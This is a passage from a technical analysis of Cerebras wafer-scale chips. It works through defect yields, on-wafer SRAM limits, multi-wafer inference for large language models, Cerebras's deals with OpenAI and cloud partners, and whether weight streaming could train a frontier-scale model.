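A country without access to TSMC might have to make its chips in a factory that produces many more defects. At 0.005 defects per mm², a WSE-3 would have 231. They would disable about 11 mm² of cores, or 0.3% of the cores Cerebras already holds back. An H100-sized die would have four defects on average, and fewer than 2% of these dies would have none.

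Chipmakers do sell large dies with defects in them, so the share of flawless dies understates what a poor factory could produce. The result depends on how much of the chip has no spare. A defect in a shared circuit, such as one that distributes the clock signal, can ruin everything that relies on it. If a fraction *f* of the chip's area has no backup, the yield is

Y = e^(−D × A × f).

At the normal defect density, the WSE-3 would have a yield of only 63% if 1% of its area had no backup (*f* = 1%). To reach 95%, Cerebras would have to limit the area without backup to about 0.1% of the wafer, or 46 mm². So if Xie and colleagues are right that nearly every wafer is usable, Cerebras has provided backup for almost the entire wafer.

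Lal models a different limit, the reach of the extra wires. They can bypass one dead core in a column but not two adjacent ones, so in the model's basic setting a wafer fails if any dead core lies directly above another. A wafer has about 965,000 such pairs of cores. At the normal defect density, the chance that both cores in a pair are dead is about 2 in a billion, so roughly one wafer in 500 would fail. At five times that density, each pair is 25 times as likely to fail, and about one wafer in 20 would be lost.

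| | 0.001 defects per mm² | 0.005 defects per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Average defects on a WSE-3 | 46 | 231 |
| Chance of a flawless WSE-3 | 1 in 10^20 | 1 in 10^100 |
| WSE-3 core area lost | 2.2 mm² | 11 mm² |
| WSE-3 yield under Lal's rules | 99.8% | 95% |
| WSE-3 yield if 0.1% of the area has no backup | 95% | 79% |
| Flawless 814 mm² dies | 44% | 1.7% |
| Core area lost on 72 such dies, by Cerebras's method | 361 mm² | 1,805 mm² |
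| Yield of 814 mm² dies if half the area has no backup | 67% | 13% |

The last row is pessimistic, since designers can build spares into caches and memory controllers too. A wafer-scale design tolerates scattered defects well, so a factory with poor yields might get usable wafers from a process that ruined most of its large conventional dies. The price of the failed wafers would matter little, but they would reduce output in a country with few advanced lithography machines, because each one uses machine time that could have produced another chip.

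Such a factory also has simpler options. At the higher defect density, 61% of 100 mm² dies would have no defects. If the factory had access to advanced packaging, it could supply these dies for a system-on-wafer like Tesla's Dojo.

These calculations assume that defects fall independently and that each one kills a single core. Real defects often cluster, because a scratch or a stray particle can damage many neighbouring circuits at once. Clustering helps a company that cuts its wafers into dies, because the damage falls on fewer of them. On a wafer-scale chip, a cluster uses up the spare cores in one place, and spares on the other side of the wafer can't replace them. A new or badly controlled process is likely to produce more clusters as well as more defects, so the 95% in the table is probably too high for a factory running one.

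A defect can also short a power wire to ground. Rerouting messages around the core doesn't stop the current, so the designers need some way to cut off power to the damaged area. Otherwise, the short may heat the silicon around it and lower the voltage for neighbouring cores.

Whole regions of a wafer can also turn out slow. An ordinary chipmaker sorts its dies by speed and sells the slower ones as a cheaper model, but Cerebras has to run fast and slow regions together on one chip. According to steve.blog, each field has its own local clock, so a single timing signal does not have to cross the whole wafer. But cores in different fields still exchange results, so a slow field can delay the others. Spare cores cannot make up for this if most of a field is slow, since even 12 spare rows replace only about 7% of its cores. A factory with an uneven process might therefore have to lower the clock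 speed of the entire wafer, and its chips would work but run slower than TSMC's.

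## Running large models on 44 gigabytes per wafer

Cerebras can work around defects with spare cores, but it has no similar remedy for the wafer's small memory. The limit matters most in inference, which means running a trained model to answer users and is now the main use of Cerebras machines. Inference runs at full speed only if the SRAM holds the model's weights and the key-value caches of all conversations in progress.

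The WSE-3 wafer's 44 GB is only about a fifth more than the 36 GB in one twelve-layer HBM3E stack. Nvidia's B300 GPU has eight of these stacks, which hold 288 GB, or 6.5 times as much as the wafer. The B300's dense 16-bit speed is about 2.25 petaflops, so it has 128 GB of fast memory per petaflop, compared with 2.8 GB for the WSE-3.

At two bytes per weight, 44 GB can hold 22 billion weights. Developers often round weights to 4 bits for inference, which lets a wafer hold 88 billion. The open models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 have 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion weights.

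### Why the memory barely grows

SRAM has almost stopped shrinking, which is why the third-generation wafer gained only 4 GB over the second. Newer processes offer little more. An SRAM cell, the circuit that stores one bit, covers 0.021 square micrometres at 5 nm. According to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022), the cell is the same size in TSMC's N3E, a 3 nm process, and only 5% smaller in another 3 nm version.

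The 2 nm process modestly increases memory density. Its SRAM cell still measures 0.021 square micrometres, according to Lapedus in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, but TSMC has trimmed the supporting circuits. Lammers reports in Semiconductor Digest that the resulting density is 38.1 megabits per mm², up from 32 at 5 nm. A 2 nm wafer with the same layout as the WSE-3 would therefore hold about 52 GB.

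Cerebras could also give SRAM more of the wafer, but SRAM already takes up about half. Even a wafer with no cores would hold only about 88 GB at the present density, less than a third of the stacked memory on one GPU.

The 44 GB of memory may take up more of the wafer than it has to. At TSMC's quoted density, it would fit into 11,000 mm², about a quarter of the wafer. The WSE-3 probably needs twice that area because its memory is split into 900,000 small blocks, one per core, each with its own access circuits. Larger blocks would take less space, but fewer cores could read at once, and the wafer would lose some of the bandwidth that customers buy it for. Cerebras plans instead to stack DRAM on a later wafer.

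### Why wafers are hard to join

GPU makers get around the memory limit of one chip by pooling the memory of many. The 72 GPUs in an Nvidia GB300 rack have a total of about 20 terabytes (TB) of HBM, and each can exchange 900 GB per second with the others. A whole WSE-3 can exchange only 150 GB per second with the outside. Refilling the wafer's SRAM at that rate would take 0.3 seconds, whereas the cores can read all of it in two microseconds.

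The shortage arises because all 84 fields must carry the same pattern. If Cerebras drew a transceiver along the pattern's top edge, only the 12 copies in the top row would be at the wafer's edge.

Xie and colleagues put the size of a high-speed transceiver at 1 to 3 mm². If Cerebras added ten to the pattern, at 2 mm² each, they would take up less than 4% of the wafer. The 120 copies in the top row could carry about 1.7 TB per second if each ran at 112 gigabits per second, the speed Groq uses. The lost area would be bearable, but ten transceivers side by side would block most of an 18 mm field edge, where the wires between cores cross from one field to the next. Messages would have to detour around them at every one of these boundaries on the wafer. The transceivers' analog circuits also interfere with nearby logic, so they need empty space around them.

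The wafer's size makes the problem worse. The WSE-3 has 57 times the area of an H100 die, but its edge is only about 7.5 times as long, so even with connections as dense as Nvidia's, it would have far less bandwidth per core.

The CS-4 raises outside bandwidth to 300 GB per second per wafer. Since the Turbo's cores also run twice as fast, the ratio of arithmetic to outside bandwidth stays the same. The delay for messages between wafers has improved more, from five microseconds to as little as two, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*. Cerebras says wafers can connect without a switch, both within a rack and between racks.

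Cerebras is also working with the optics company Ranovus on a second wafer that would carry light signals. This wafer would be bonded to the face of the processor and send data out through the top instead of the edges. Xie and colleagues point out that optical parts are sensitive to temperature and would sit directly against a very hot chip. Cerebras told them that language models do not need the extra bandwidth and that it wants the optical wafer for scientific computing.

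### Splitting a model by layer

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers representing the current token, called its activations, and passes a new list to the next layer. Operators of GPU clusters often divide every layer among several chips, which must then combine their partial results, typically twice per layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so one token would require about 160 exchanges. If wafers divided layers this way, at five microseconds per exchange, they would spend 0.8 milliseconds per token waiting for messages.

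Cerebras instead gives each wafer a run of complete layers, whose weights never leave it. This is called pipeline parallelism. Llama 3 70B needs four wafers, so each token requires only four transfers, including the one that returns the result to the first wafer. Between layers, the model represents a token as 8,192 numbers, or 16 kilobytes at two bytes each. Sending them takes about a tenth of a microsecond at 150 GB per second, so nearly all the delay is the fixed travel time. Cerebras (2026) describes the same scheme for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that it runs on several CS-3s.

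The scheme is fast but uses memory awkwardly. A model has to finish one token before it can start the next, so only one of the four wafers is working for each user at any moment. To keep all four busy, the operator has to serve at least four users at once, and each needs memory for its own key-value cache.

Each wafer stores the part of every cache that belongs to its own layers. With four wafers and four users, each wafer holds a quarter of four caches, which is as much data as one conversation's complete cache. A full pipeline takes up this much memory on every wafer, no matter how many wafers are added.

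Four wafers provide 176 GB, of which the weights of Llama 3 70B take 140 GB. Split among four users, the remaining 36 GB gives each 9 GB, enough for about 27,000 tokens at 16-bit precision. That is short by current standards. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from coding agents such as Claude Code and found a median length of 96,300 tokens. Almost half exceeded 128,000 tokens, the limit on Cerebras's public service at the time.

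### A model with two trillion weights

At 4 bits per weight, a model with two trillion weights takes up

2,000 billion × 0.5 bytes = 1,000 GB.

Dividing by 44 GB gives 22.7, so the weights alone need 23 wafers. That would leave only 12 GB across all the wafers, and programs and temporary results need some of it. Four GPUs with eight stacks each could hold the same model with 152 GB to spare.

Now add the users. If each conversation has a cache of *c* gigabytes, a full pipeline leaves 44 − *c* gigabytes on each wafer for weights, so the number of wafers is at least

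N = 1,000 ÷ (44 − c).

| Cache per conversation | Wafers needed |
|---|---|
| None | 23 |
| 5 GB | 26 |
| 20 GB | 42 |
| 40 GB | 250 |

An operator could use fewer wafers by leaving some of them idle part of the time, but the table shows why the size of the cache matters so much. Multi-head latent attention, a technique from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, stores the cache in compressed form. Patel and Singh estimate that this makes the cache roughly ten times smaller than in the original design, in which every part of the attention mechanism keeps its own entries. Models that use latent attention belong near the top of the table.

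All this silicon makes the model faster for the user. If the model uses all of its weights for every token, each of the four GPUs has to read 250 GB from its stacks per token. At the B300's memory bandwidth of 8 TB per second, that takes about 31 milliseconds, which limits a user to about 32 tokens per second. The wafers read weights so fast that arithmetic becomes the limit. Running four trillion operations on one wafer after another takes 0.26 milliseconds, and 23 transfers at five microseconds each add 0.12 milliseconds. This limits a user to about 2,700 tokens per second.

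Real systems fall well short of these ceilings. Most large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. This means fewer weights to read and less arithmetic. But the unused weights still have to be in memory, because the next token may use them, so a mixture of experts takes as many wafers as a dense model of the same total size.

### Whether large models are worth running this way

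In May 2026, Xie and colleagues argued that wafers were a costly way to serve large models, using DeepSeek V4 as their main example. They estimated that a customer could buy five GB300 racks for the price of 24 CS-3s. The racks would have about 100 TB of fast memory, compared with about 1 TB on the wafers, and would do about 14 times as much arithmetic if the GPUs used their 4-bit mode, which the wafers lack. The wafers would answer each user much faster, but the racks could serve many more people and longer conversations.

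Xie and colleagues also looked at which models Cerebras offered. The largest in full production on its public service had 120 billion weights, and the largest available as a preview had 355 billion. Cerebras had withdrawn Llama models of 70 and 405 billion weights, possibly because they cost too much to run. It had never publicly offered DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2, two of the most popular large open models of 2025. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which OpenAI launched on the wafers in February 2026, was a small model trained on the output of a model more than ten times its size.

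Six days after that article, Cerebras (2026) offered stronger evidence for its side when it announced customer trials of Kimi K2.6, the first open model with a trillion weights that it had served. It kept the weights at 4 bits and spread them over several wafers, at least 12 by the calculation above. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens per second, 6.7 times the speed of the fastest GPU-based service it had tested. The measurement was independent, but it used a private connection that Cerebras provided, so it is weak evidence of speed under the load of many paying users.

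GPT-5.6 Sol followed in August. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) described it as the company's most intelligent model at the time. It runs on Cerebras at up to 750 tokens per second, as much as 14 times its standard speed. According to Cerebras, the wafers use the same weights, precision and context settings as OpenAI's ordinary service, so this is the full model rather than a smaller one like Codex-Spark. OpenAI's own announcement leaves little doubt that wafers without HBM can run a frontier model.

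The cost is less clear. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) says the company's approach "scales smoothly with model size", and Cerebras said at the Hot Chips conference that SRAM already scales economically to models like Sol. But Cerebras has not disclosed how many wafers one copy of Sol needs, and OpenAI has not published the model's size. OpenAI offered the fast mode only to selected customers, with wider access to follow as capacity grew. That suggests wafers were scarce, though it could also mean OpenAI was being cautious with a new product.

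Cerebras's own plans support part of the case against it. The company says that stacked DRAM will allow the same kind of service with a tenth of the equipment, which suggests that the present number of wafers is large. Xie and colleagues had predicted that a model of more than a trillion weights with a very long context would run below 1,000 tokens per second on the wafers, at a high price. The speed of 750 tokens per second is in line with that.

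Developers can also design a model to fit the hardware. The blogger mtslive, in *The Sol Also Rises*, suspects that OpenAI did this with Sol. mtslive's reasons are that Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.5, was not available on Cerebras and that OpenAI reportedly finished the first stage of Sol's training two months after announcing the Cerebras deal. The timing is weak evidence, since two months is very little time to redesign a model. But OpenAI had been negotiating before the announcement, and a company that plans to run its models on wafers has good reason to keep their weights and caches small.

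### The OpenAI contract

OpenAI and Cerebras signed their 750-megawatt agreement in December 2025, and OpenAI (2026) announced it the following month. Cerebras is to deliver the capacity in stages. The contract is worth more than $20 billion, according to Converge Digest's *Cerebras Posts Q1 Revenue, Expands OpenAI and AWS Partnerships* (2026). Xie and colleagues report that each stage runs for three or four years, and that OpenAI has an option on another 1.25 gigawatts.

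The 750 megawatts could power about 30,000 WSE-3s at 25 kW each, or about 17,000 Turbo wafers at 45 kW each, if the wafers used all of it. Either group would match the dense arithmetic speed of roughly half a million H100s. The true figure will be lower because cooling, network equipment and supporting servers also need power, but counting HBM stacks would still leave out a very large amount of computing. The 30,000 wafers would hold only as much fast memory as 4,600 GPUs with 288 GB each.

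OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest, but Cerebras owes no interest if it repays the loan by delivering computing capacity. OpenAI received warrants, rights to buy shares at almost no cost, that could eventually give it up to 12% of the company. Most of them take effect only as Cerebras delivers capacity. The contract shows strong demand for fast inference, but OpenAI is not quite a disinterested customer.

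Cerebras had $26 billion of orders outstanding at the end of September 2026, according to Wheatley's *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (2026). A significant part came from OpenAI. Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft have also signed deals, but the total rose by only about $1 billion in the quarter, so the newer deals are probably small. Cerebras also needs somewhere to put the machines. The Energy Mag's *Cerebras Systems Details Q2 2026 Results* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 it had secured just over 600 megawatts of data-centre capacity for delivery by the end of 2027.

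### HBM comes back in the machine next door

Cerebras already uses outside memory for caches that do not fit on the wafer. The DDR5 server beside each CS-3 has about 136 times as much memory as the wafer and can store the cache of a paused conversation, for instance while the user reads an answer. The cache has to return to the wafer before the model can continue. If the wafer had to fetch a 5 GB cache from the server for every token, each fetch would take 33 milliseconds at 150 GB per second, limiting the user to at most 30 tokens per second.

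In 2026 Cerebras also began pairing its wafers with accelerators that have HBM, because the two stages of inference need different amounts of memory bandwidth. During prefill, the model reads the user's prompt and builds the key-value cache. It can process all the prompt's tokens together, so each weight fetched from memory is used in many calculations, and HBM is fast enough. During decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time and needs the higher bandwidth of the wafer's SRAM. Running prefill on a wafer occupies expensive SRAM that it hardly needs.

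| Partner | Announced | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | March 2026 | Trainium | CS-3 |
| AMD | July 2026 | Helios racks | Cerebras wafers |
| Nvidia | December 2026 | GB300 racks | CS-3 |

In the AWS arrangement described by Cerebras (2026), Amazon's Trainium chips compute the cache and send it over a network to the wafers. Even a low-bandwidth connection is enough because the cache is sent once per request instead of once per token. For a Llama 3 70B conversation of 64,000 tokens, the cache is about 21 GB. Each of the four wafers needs only the quarter for its own layers, which it could receive in about 35 milliseconds.

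These partnerships are at an early stage. Amazon (2026) said in March that the service would start within a couple of months, but by August Cerebras expected it in the first quarter of 2027, according to Zhitong Finance's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call* (2026). Nvidia and Cerebras said on 1 December that installation in customers' data centres had begun and that Cerebras's own cloud would offer the combination before the end of the year. Their plans for 2027 include Nvidia's next racks, called Vera Rubin, and Cerebras's CS-4 and CS-5. ServeTheHome interprets the CS-4's design as a hedge because its replaceable network modules prepare the wafer to be one part of a mixed cluster.

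Most of these wafers would then work beside chips that contain HBM, and inspectors who found the HBM accelerators might also find the wafers. But the wafers can run without those chips, and the pairing is a way to save money. Cerebras and AWS also plan to offer wafer-only service, which they recommend for customers whose mix of long prompts and long answers keeps changing.

The companies' own estimates suggest how much an operator without HBM would lose. Cerebras says that adding Trainium produces five times as much fast output from the same amount of equipment. AMD (2026) estimates that adding its racks produces up to five times as many tokens per second per watt, based on computer modelling with Kimi K2.6. Both companies are selling the combination, and neither figure comes from a running service. If the figures are right, an operator with wafers alone would get about a fifth of the output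 on suitable workloads, at the same speed for each user.

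## Training a frontier model on Cerebras wafers

Training takes far more memory than inference. In *Training Giant Neural Networks Using Weight Streaming on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Systems*, Hall, Schreiber and Lie count 16 bytes for every weight. Four hold the weight itself, and four hold its gradient, a number showing how the weight should change. The other eight hold two running averages for Adam, a common optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into new weights). At 16 bytes per weight, a model with two trillion weights needs 32 TB, compared with the 44 GB on a wafer.

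Cerebras designed its training system so that none of this has to stay on the wafer. In weight streaming, which the company described in that 2021 white paper, outside servers store the weights and send them through the wafer one layer at a time. The servers' memory then limits the size of the model. But all the weights have to pass through the wafer's narrow outside connection at every step.

### One training step

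Training works through a large collection of text in batches. At each step the model predicts the tokens in one batch, the computer calculates how each weight contributed to the errors, and the optimizer adjusts the weights.

A Cerebras cluster divides this work between the wafers and two groups of servers. MemoryX servers store the weights and the optimizer's data, and SwarmX servers connect MemoryX to the wafers. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, describes both as ordinary x86 servers, with flash storage as an option in MemoryX. A step goes as follows:

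1. Each wafer receives its own share of the batch and keeps it in SRAM.
2. MemoryX sends out the first layer's weights, rounded to two bytes each, and SwarmX copies them to every wafer. The cores multiply each weight by the activations they hold for their tokens, then discard it. The results are the activations for the next layer, whose weights are already on their way. This continues to the last layer and is called the forward pass.
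3. In the backward pass, MemoryX sends all the layers again in reverse order. Each wafer combines them with the activations it saved earlier to calculate gradients for its share of the batch.
4. The wafers send their gradients back at four bytes each. SwarmX adds them together on the way, so MemoryX receives one total for the whole cluster.
5. Processors in MemoryX run the optimizer, and the next step starts with the new weights.

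Every wafer runs the whole model on different text (data parallelism), so one MemoryX can serve the entire cluster. Hall and colleagues allow 20 bytes per weight, including a working copy, so two trillion weights take 40 TB regardless of the number of wafers. Seven of the 6 TB DDR5 servers that come with the CS-3 would have enough memory.

### What Cerebras machines have trained

At the CS-3's launch in March 2024, Cerebras said that it could train models with up to 24 trillion weights, using 1.2 petabytes of outside memory and up to 2,048 machines. The 24 trillion is a limit on storage. Training such a model would be a different matter, because each weight takes part in about six operations per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) is therefore about

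6 × weights × tokens.

By a common rule of thumb, a model needs at least 20 tokens of text per weight. For 24 trillion weights, that comes to 480 trillion tokens, and training on them requires 7×10^28 FLOP. If all 2,048 machines ran at 40% of their peak dense speed, this would take about 170 years.

The models that developers have finished on Cerebras machines are far smaller.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Total FLOP |
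|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT-6.7B | 6.7 billion | 133 billion | 6×10^21 |
| BTLM-3B-8K | 2.6 billion | 627 billion | 1.6×10^22 |
| Jais-30B-v3 | 30 billion | 1.3 trillion | about 2×10^23 |
| Jais 2 70B | 70 billion | about 2.2 trillion | about 9×10^23 |

The first two totals come from *Scaling with Collapse* (2025). The Jais totals follow from the formula above. The token count for Jais-30B-v3 comes from slides that Cerebras (2024) prepared for Argonne National Laboratory.

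Jais 2, an Arabic and English model, appears to be the largest model trained on Cerebras machines. *Jais 2* (2026), by a team from an Abu Dhabi university, the company Inception and Cerebras, reports that the final runs used up to 64 CS-2s, the generation before the CS-3. Each CS-2 has a dense speed of 7.5 petaflops, so 64 of them match about 485 H100s. At 40% utilization, they would take around eight weeks to perform 9×10^23 FLOP.

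The team reports that 64 machines ran nearly 64 times as fast as one. But the last stage of training ran on Nvidia GPUs. That stage used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and learns from their scores. Frontier developers now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, so the Cerebras record does not cover an important part of how they train.

A better-known demonstration used a much larger model. In December 2024 Cerebras (2024) announced that researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, had trained a model with a trillion weights on a single CS-3. Sandia National Labs' *Sandia deploys cutting-edge Cerebras CS-3 testbed for AI workloads* says the laboratory had installed a CS-3 that October. The MemoryX for the demonstration held 55 TB of standard DDR5, which the team bought and set up within days. The researchers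 ran the first training steps, and the model's errors fell as expected. They then moved to 16 machines, which together were 15.3 times as fast as one.

The Sandia test showed that weight streaming can handle a trillion weights without HBM, but it did not produce a trained model. At 20 tokens per weight, a full training run would require 1.2×10^26 FLOP, which would take about 600 years on one CS-3 at 40% utilization, or about 40 years on 16. The announcement also doesn't give the batch size, which matters a great deal in larger clusters.

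### How large a frontier run is

Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. That is more than 500 times the total for Jais 2. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) says that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold each year, so the largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger than Grok 4's.

Developers no longer publish these totals, and outside estimates are rough. In 2025 Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quoted Josh You of Epoch AI, who did not expect a run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. More recent estimates suggest it happened sooner. A commenter under the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* put Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud at about 10^27 FLOP each, reasoning that 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilization with 8-bit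 arithmetic would perform 1.3×10^27 operations. Another forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, uses the same figure for the largest model of 2026, which it says is probably Mythos 5.

Both estimates are based on the computing power each company probably had, and neither company has confirmed them. The calculations below use 5×10^26, the better-documented figure. A run of 1.3×10^27 would need 2.6 times the chips and power.

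### Chips, power and silicon

The following figures are calculations from published specifications, and Cerebras has not endorsed them. They assume that the run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilization. The chips then need a combined peak speed of

5×10^26 ÷ 8.64 million ÷ 0.4 ≈ 1.45×10^20 operations per second.

Dividing by each chip's dense 16-bit speed gives the number of chips.

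| | Run of 5×10^26 FLOP | Run of 1.3×10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| WSE-3 wafers | 9,300 | 24,000 |
| Power at the wafers | 230 MW | 600 MW |
| WSE-3 Turbo wafers | 4,600 | 12,000 |
| Power at the wafers | 210 MW | 540 MW |
| H100s | 146,000 | 380,000 |
| Power at the processors and their HBM | 100 MW | 270 MW |

Cerebras could plausibly supply this many. The 750 megawatts in OpenAI's contract could power about 17,000 Turbo wafers, and the smaller run would need just over a quarter of that number. But 9,300 machines is four and a half times as many as in the largest cluster Cerebras advertised for the CS-3, and 145 times as many as were used to train Jais 2.

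Connecting the wafers would also take many servers. SwarmX servers form a tree in which each server passes weights to four branches. In the CS-2 clusters that Lockwood describes, an enclosure of 12 SwarmX servers can supply all 12 network links on each of four wafers. If Cerebras kept that layout, a tree for 9,300 wafers would take about 3,100 enclosures, or 37,000 servers.

Two details could make the wafers look worse. First, The Next Web gives the Turbo a dense speed of 25 petaflops instead of the 31.3 implied by Cerebras's 8:1 ratio, which would raise the number of Turbo wafers needed from 4,600 to 5,800. Second, the H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, whereas Xie and colleagues list the same speed for the WSE-3 at both sizes. A developer who can train in 8 bits would need only 73,000 H100s, but the same number of wafers as for 16-bit training.

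GPUs also provide more arithmetic per wafer. A wafer cut into 72 H100 dies would provide 71 petaflops if every die worked, compared with 15.6 for a WSE-3 and 31.3 for a Turbo. About 2,000 such wafers could supply the 146,000 H100s. In practice many dies fail, and the Turbo would match the wafer of H100s if only 44% of the H100 dies were saleable. Xie and colleagues' figure of "well below 50%" for dies of this size would make the two about even, but it probably understates the share Nvidia can sell, because dies with some dead cores are still saleable.

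### How many tokens each wafer needs

The wafers can reach 40% utilization only if their weights arrive quickly enough. A weight takes up two bytes in the forward pass, so a connection of 150 GB per second delivers 75 billion weights per second. In the same second, the cores can perform 15.6 million billion operations, or about 208,000 for each weight that arrives. A weight takes part in two operations per token, so the wafer needs about 104,000 tokens to keep its cores busy:

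15.6×10^15 operations per second ÷ 150×10^9 bytes per second ≈ 104,000.

The backward pass needs the same number of tokens, because each weight then takes part in four operations per token and its gradient leaves the wafer as four bytes. The Turbo also needs the same number, because its ratio of arithmetic to off-wafer bandwidth is the same.

At 40% utilization, the weights can arrive more slowly, so about 42,000 tokens per wafer are enough. Across 9,300 wafers, that is a batch of about 390 million tokens, compared with 970 million at full utilization.

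Using fewer wafers and running them harder would not shrink the batch. The minimum depends only on the average speed of the whole run and the bandwidth of one wafer:

smallest batch = 5.8×10^19 operations per second ÷ 150×10^9 bytes per second ≈ 390 million tokens.

With Turbo wafers, the minimum is about 190 million. The only other ways to lower it are to train more slowly or send fewer bytes per weight.

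Published batches are much smaller. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with 3.2 million tokens per step. The Jais 2 team started with 960 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 7.9 million tokens per step, and later doubled the batch. Each of its 64 wafers then had about 246,000 tokens per step, well above the 50,000 that a CS-2 needs to run at full speed, so a cluster of that size is far from the limit.

Cerebras's claims for larger clusters do imply unusually large batches. At the CS-3's launch, the company said that 2,048 machines could train Llama 70B from scratch in one day. Llama 2, the current version at the time, had been trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the job would take 8.4×10^23 FLOP. The machines are fast enough to do this arithmetic in a day at about 30% utilization, but each training step would have to process at least 65 million tokens, four times as many as the largest Jais 2 batch.

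### Why sparse models make this worse

These figures apply to dense models, which use every weight for every token, but most large models are now mixtures of experts. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* assumes that the largest models of 2026 use one weight in eight for each token and that those of 2028 will use one in thirty. The open model Kimi K2 already uses about one in thirty.

MemoryX still has to send all the experts, because with tens of thousands of tokens on each wafer, nearly every expert will have some to process. If each token uses an eighth of the weights, each weight is used on an eighth of the tokens on average, so the wafer needs eight times as many tokens to stay busy.

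| Training run | Tokens per step |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.2 million |
| Jais 2, at the start | 7.9 million |
| Jais 2, later | 15.7 million |
| 5×10^26 FLOP, dense model, Turbo | at least 190 million |
| 5×10^26 FLOP, dense model, WSE-3 | at least 390 million |
| 5×10^26 FLOP, one weight in eight, Turbo | at least 1.5 billion |
| 5×10^26 FLOP, one weight in eight, WSE-3 | at least 3.1 billion |

A single layer of a sparse model can also be very large. Cerebras's documentation, *Weight Streaming Execution*, says the method supports models in which one layer's weights fit in the wafer's memory. If a model has two trillion weights spread evenly over 120 layers, each layer takes 33 GB at two bytes per weight. That would leave only 11 GB of SRAM for everything else, unless the software divided the layer into smaller pieces.

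### What an oversized batch costs

A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient because it averages out the peculiarities of individual texts. Beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, the gradient is accurate enough that most additional tokens are wasted. The Jais 2 team estimated this size by measuring the noise in its gradients, and doubled the batch as a result.

In the standard model of this effect, the number of tokens needed to reach a given quality is proportional to

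1 + B ÷ B_c,

where B is the batch size and B_c is the critical size. Suppose that the critical size for a frontier model is 100 million tokens, over six times the largest Jais 2 batch. A dense model on WSE-3 wafers, with a batch of 390 million, would then need about 2.4 times as many tokens as it would at the critical size. The 100-day run would take about 240 days. On Turbo wafers it would take about 150. For a model that uses one weight in eight, the same calculation gives 16 times as many tokens on the WSE-3 and eight times as many on the Turbo, which would make the run hopeless.

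The critical batch size of 100 million is a guess. Critical batch sizes tend to grow with the length of a run, and frontier developers do not publish theirs. If the true figure were 400 million, the dense run would need almost no extra tokens on either wafer, but the sparse run would still need more than twice as many tokens on the Turbo.

An operator has some ways around the problem. Spreading the run over 300 days would cut the smallest batch to a third, and a government training a model in secret might accept the delay. Groups of wafers could also train separately for many steps, each with its own copy of the weights and an ordinary batch, and combine their results only occasionally. Developers have used this approach to connect distant data centres, but mostly for models far smaller than frontier models. Each group would need its own MemoryX, which is cheap compared with the wafers.

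Cerebras could also divide the model between wafers. Hall and colleagues mention combining weight streaming with pipeline parallelism, which Cerebras already uses for inference. This does not reduce the required batch size. Each wafer receives fewer weights, but keeping every pipeline stage busy takes several groups of tokens at once, and each group has to be large enough to justify sending the weights. Dividing individual layers between wafers would reduce the batch, but the wafers would have to exchange activations at every layer over the same narrow connection.

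### Room for the activations

Weight streaming removes the weights from the wafer but leaves the activations, which the backward pass needs. Hall and colleagues estimate that a GPT-3 batch of 3.2 million tokens produces 7.5 TB of activations if each of the 96 layers saves one set. This is about 2.3 MB per token. A WSE-3 that used all its SRAM for activations could hold the activations for about 19,000 tokens. It needs 104,000 tokens to run at full speed, so it could reach only about 18% of its peak speed.

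The Jais 2 run must have had the same problem. The model has 68 layers and represents each token as 7,168 numbers, so at two bytes per number, saving one set of activations per layer takes almost a megabyte per token. For 246,000 tokens per wafer, that is about 240 GB, six times the SRAM of a CS-2. The software must have processed each wafer's tokens in smaller groups, recalculated some activations or moved some elsewhere.

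Smaller groups are the simplest remedy, but MemoryX has to send all the weights again for each one. On a CS-2, this slows training only a little for a model like Jais 2, because the machine's SRAM holds about 41,000 tokens at a time, enough for it to run at up to 82% of its peak speed.

Larger models need recomputation. The wafer saves the activations of, say, every tenth layer and discards the rest. During the backward pass, it runs each block of ten layers forward again to recover the discarded activations. For GPT-3, this reduces the number of sets in memory from 96 to about 20, and the wafer can hold around 90,000 tokens. The extra forward pass adds a third to the arithmetic. A dense model of GPT-3's size can therefore run well on the WSE-3.

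Recomputation is not enough for a sparse model. If one had the same layers and arithmetic per token as GPT-3 but eight times as many total weights, the wafer would need 830,000 tokens to run at full speed. It still has room for only 90,000, so it could reach at most 11% of its peak, and a quarter of that would be repeated work.

The remaining option is to send the activations to ordinary DRAM outside the wafer. For the sparse model just described, each token's activations would take about 16 microseconds to leave a WSE-3, while the forward pass takes 56 microseconds per token at 40% utilization. The outgoing half of the connection is mostly idle during the forward pass, so the bandwidth seems sufficient. Each wafer would need around 800 GB of outside memory, and the DDR5 server beside a CS-3 has more than seven times that.

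Simulations suggest that the simple calculation above is optimistic. *WATOS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) modelled a different wafer-scale design, with DRAM on the wafer and a 160 GB per second link to an outside computer. Training took 2.2 times as long on average when the wafer moved activations over the link as when it recomputed them, and the paper calls moving them this way impractical for wafers. The result may not carry over to Cerebras, whose wafers have no DRAM to fall back on.

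### Keeping the whole model in SRAM

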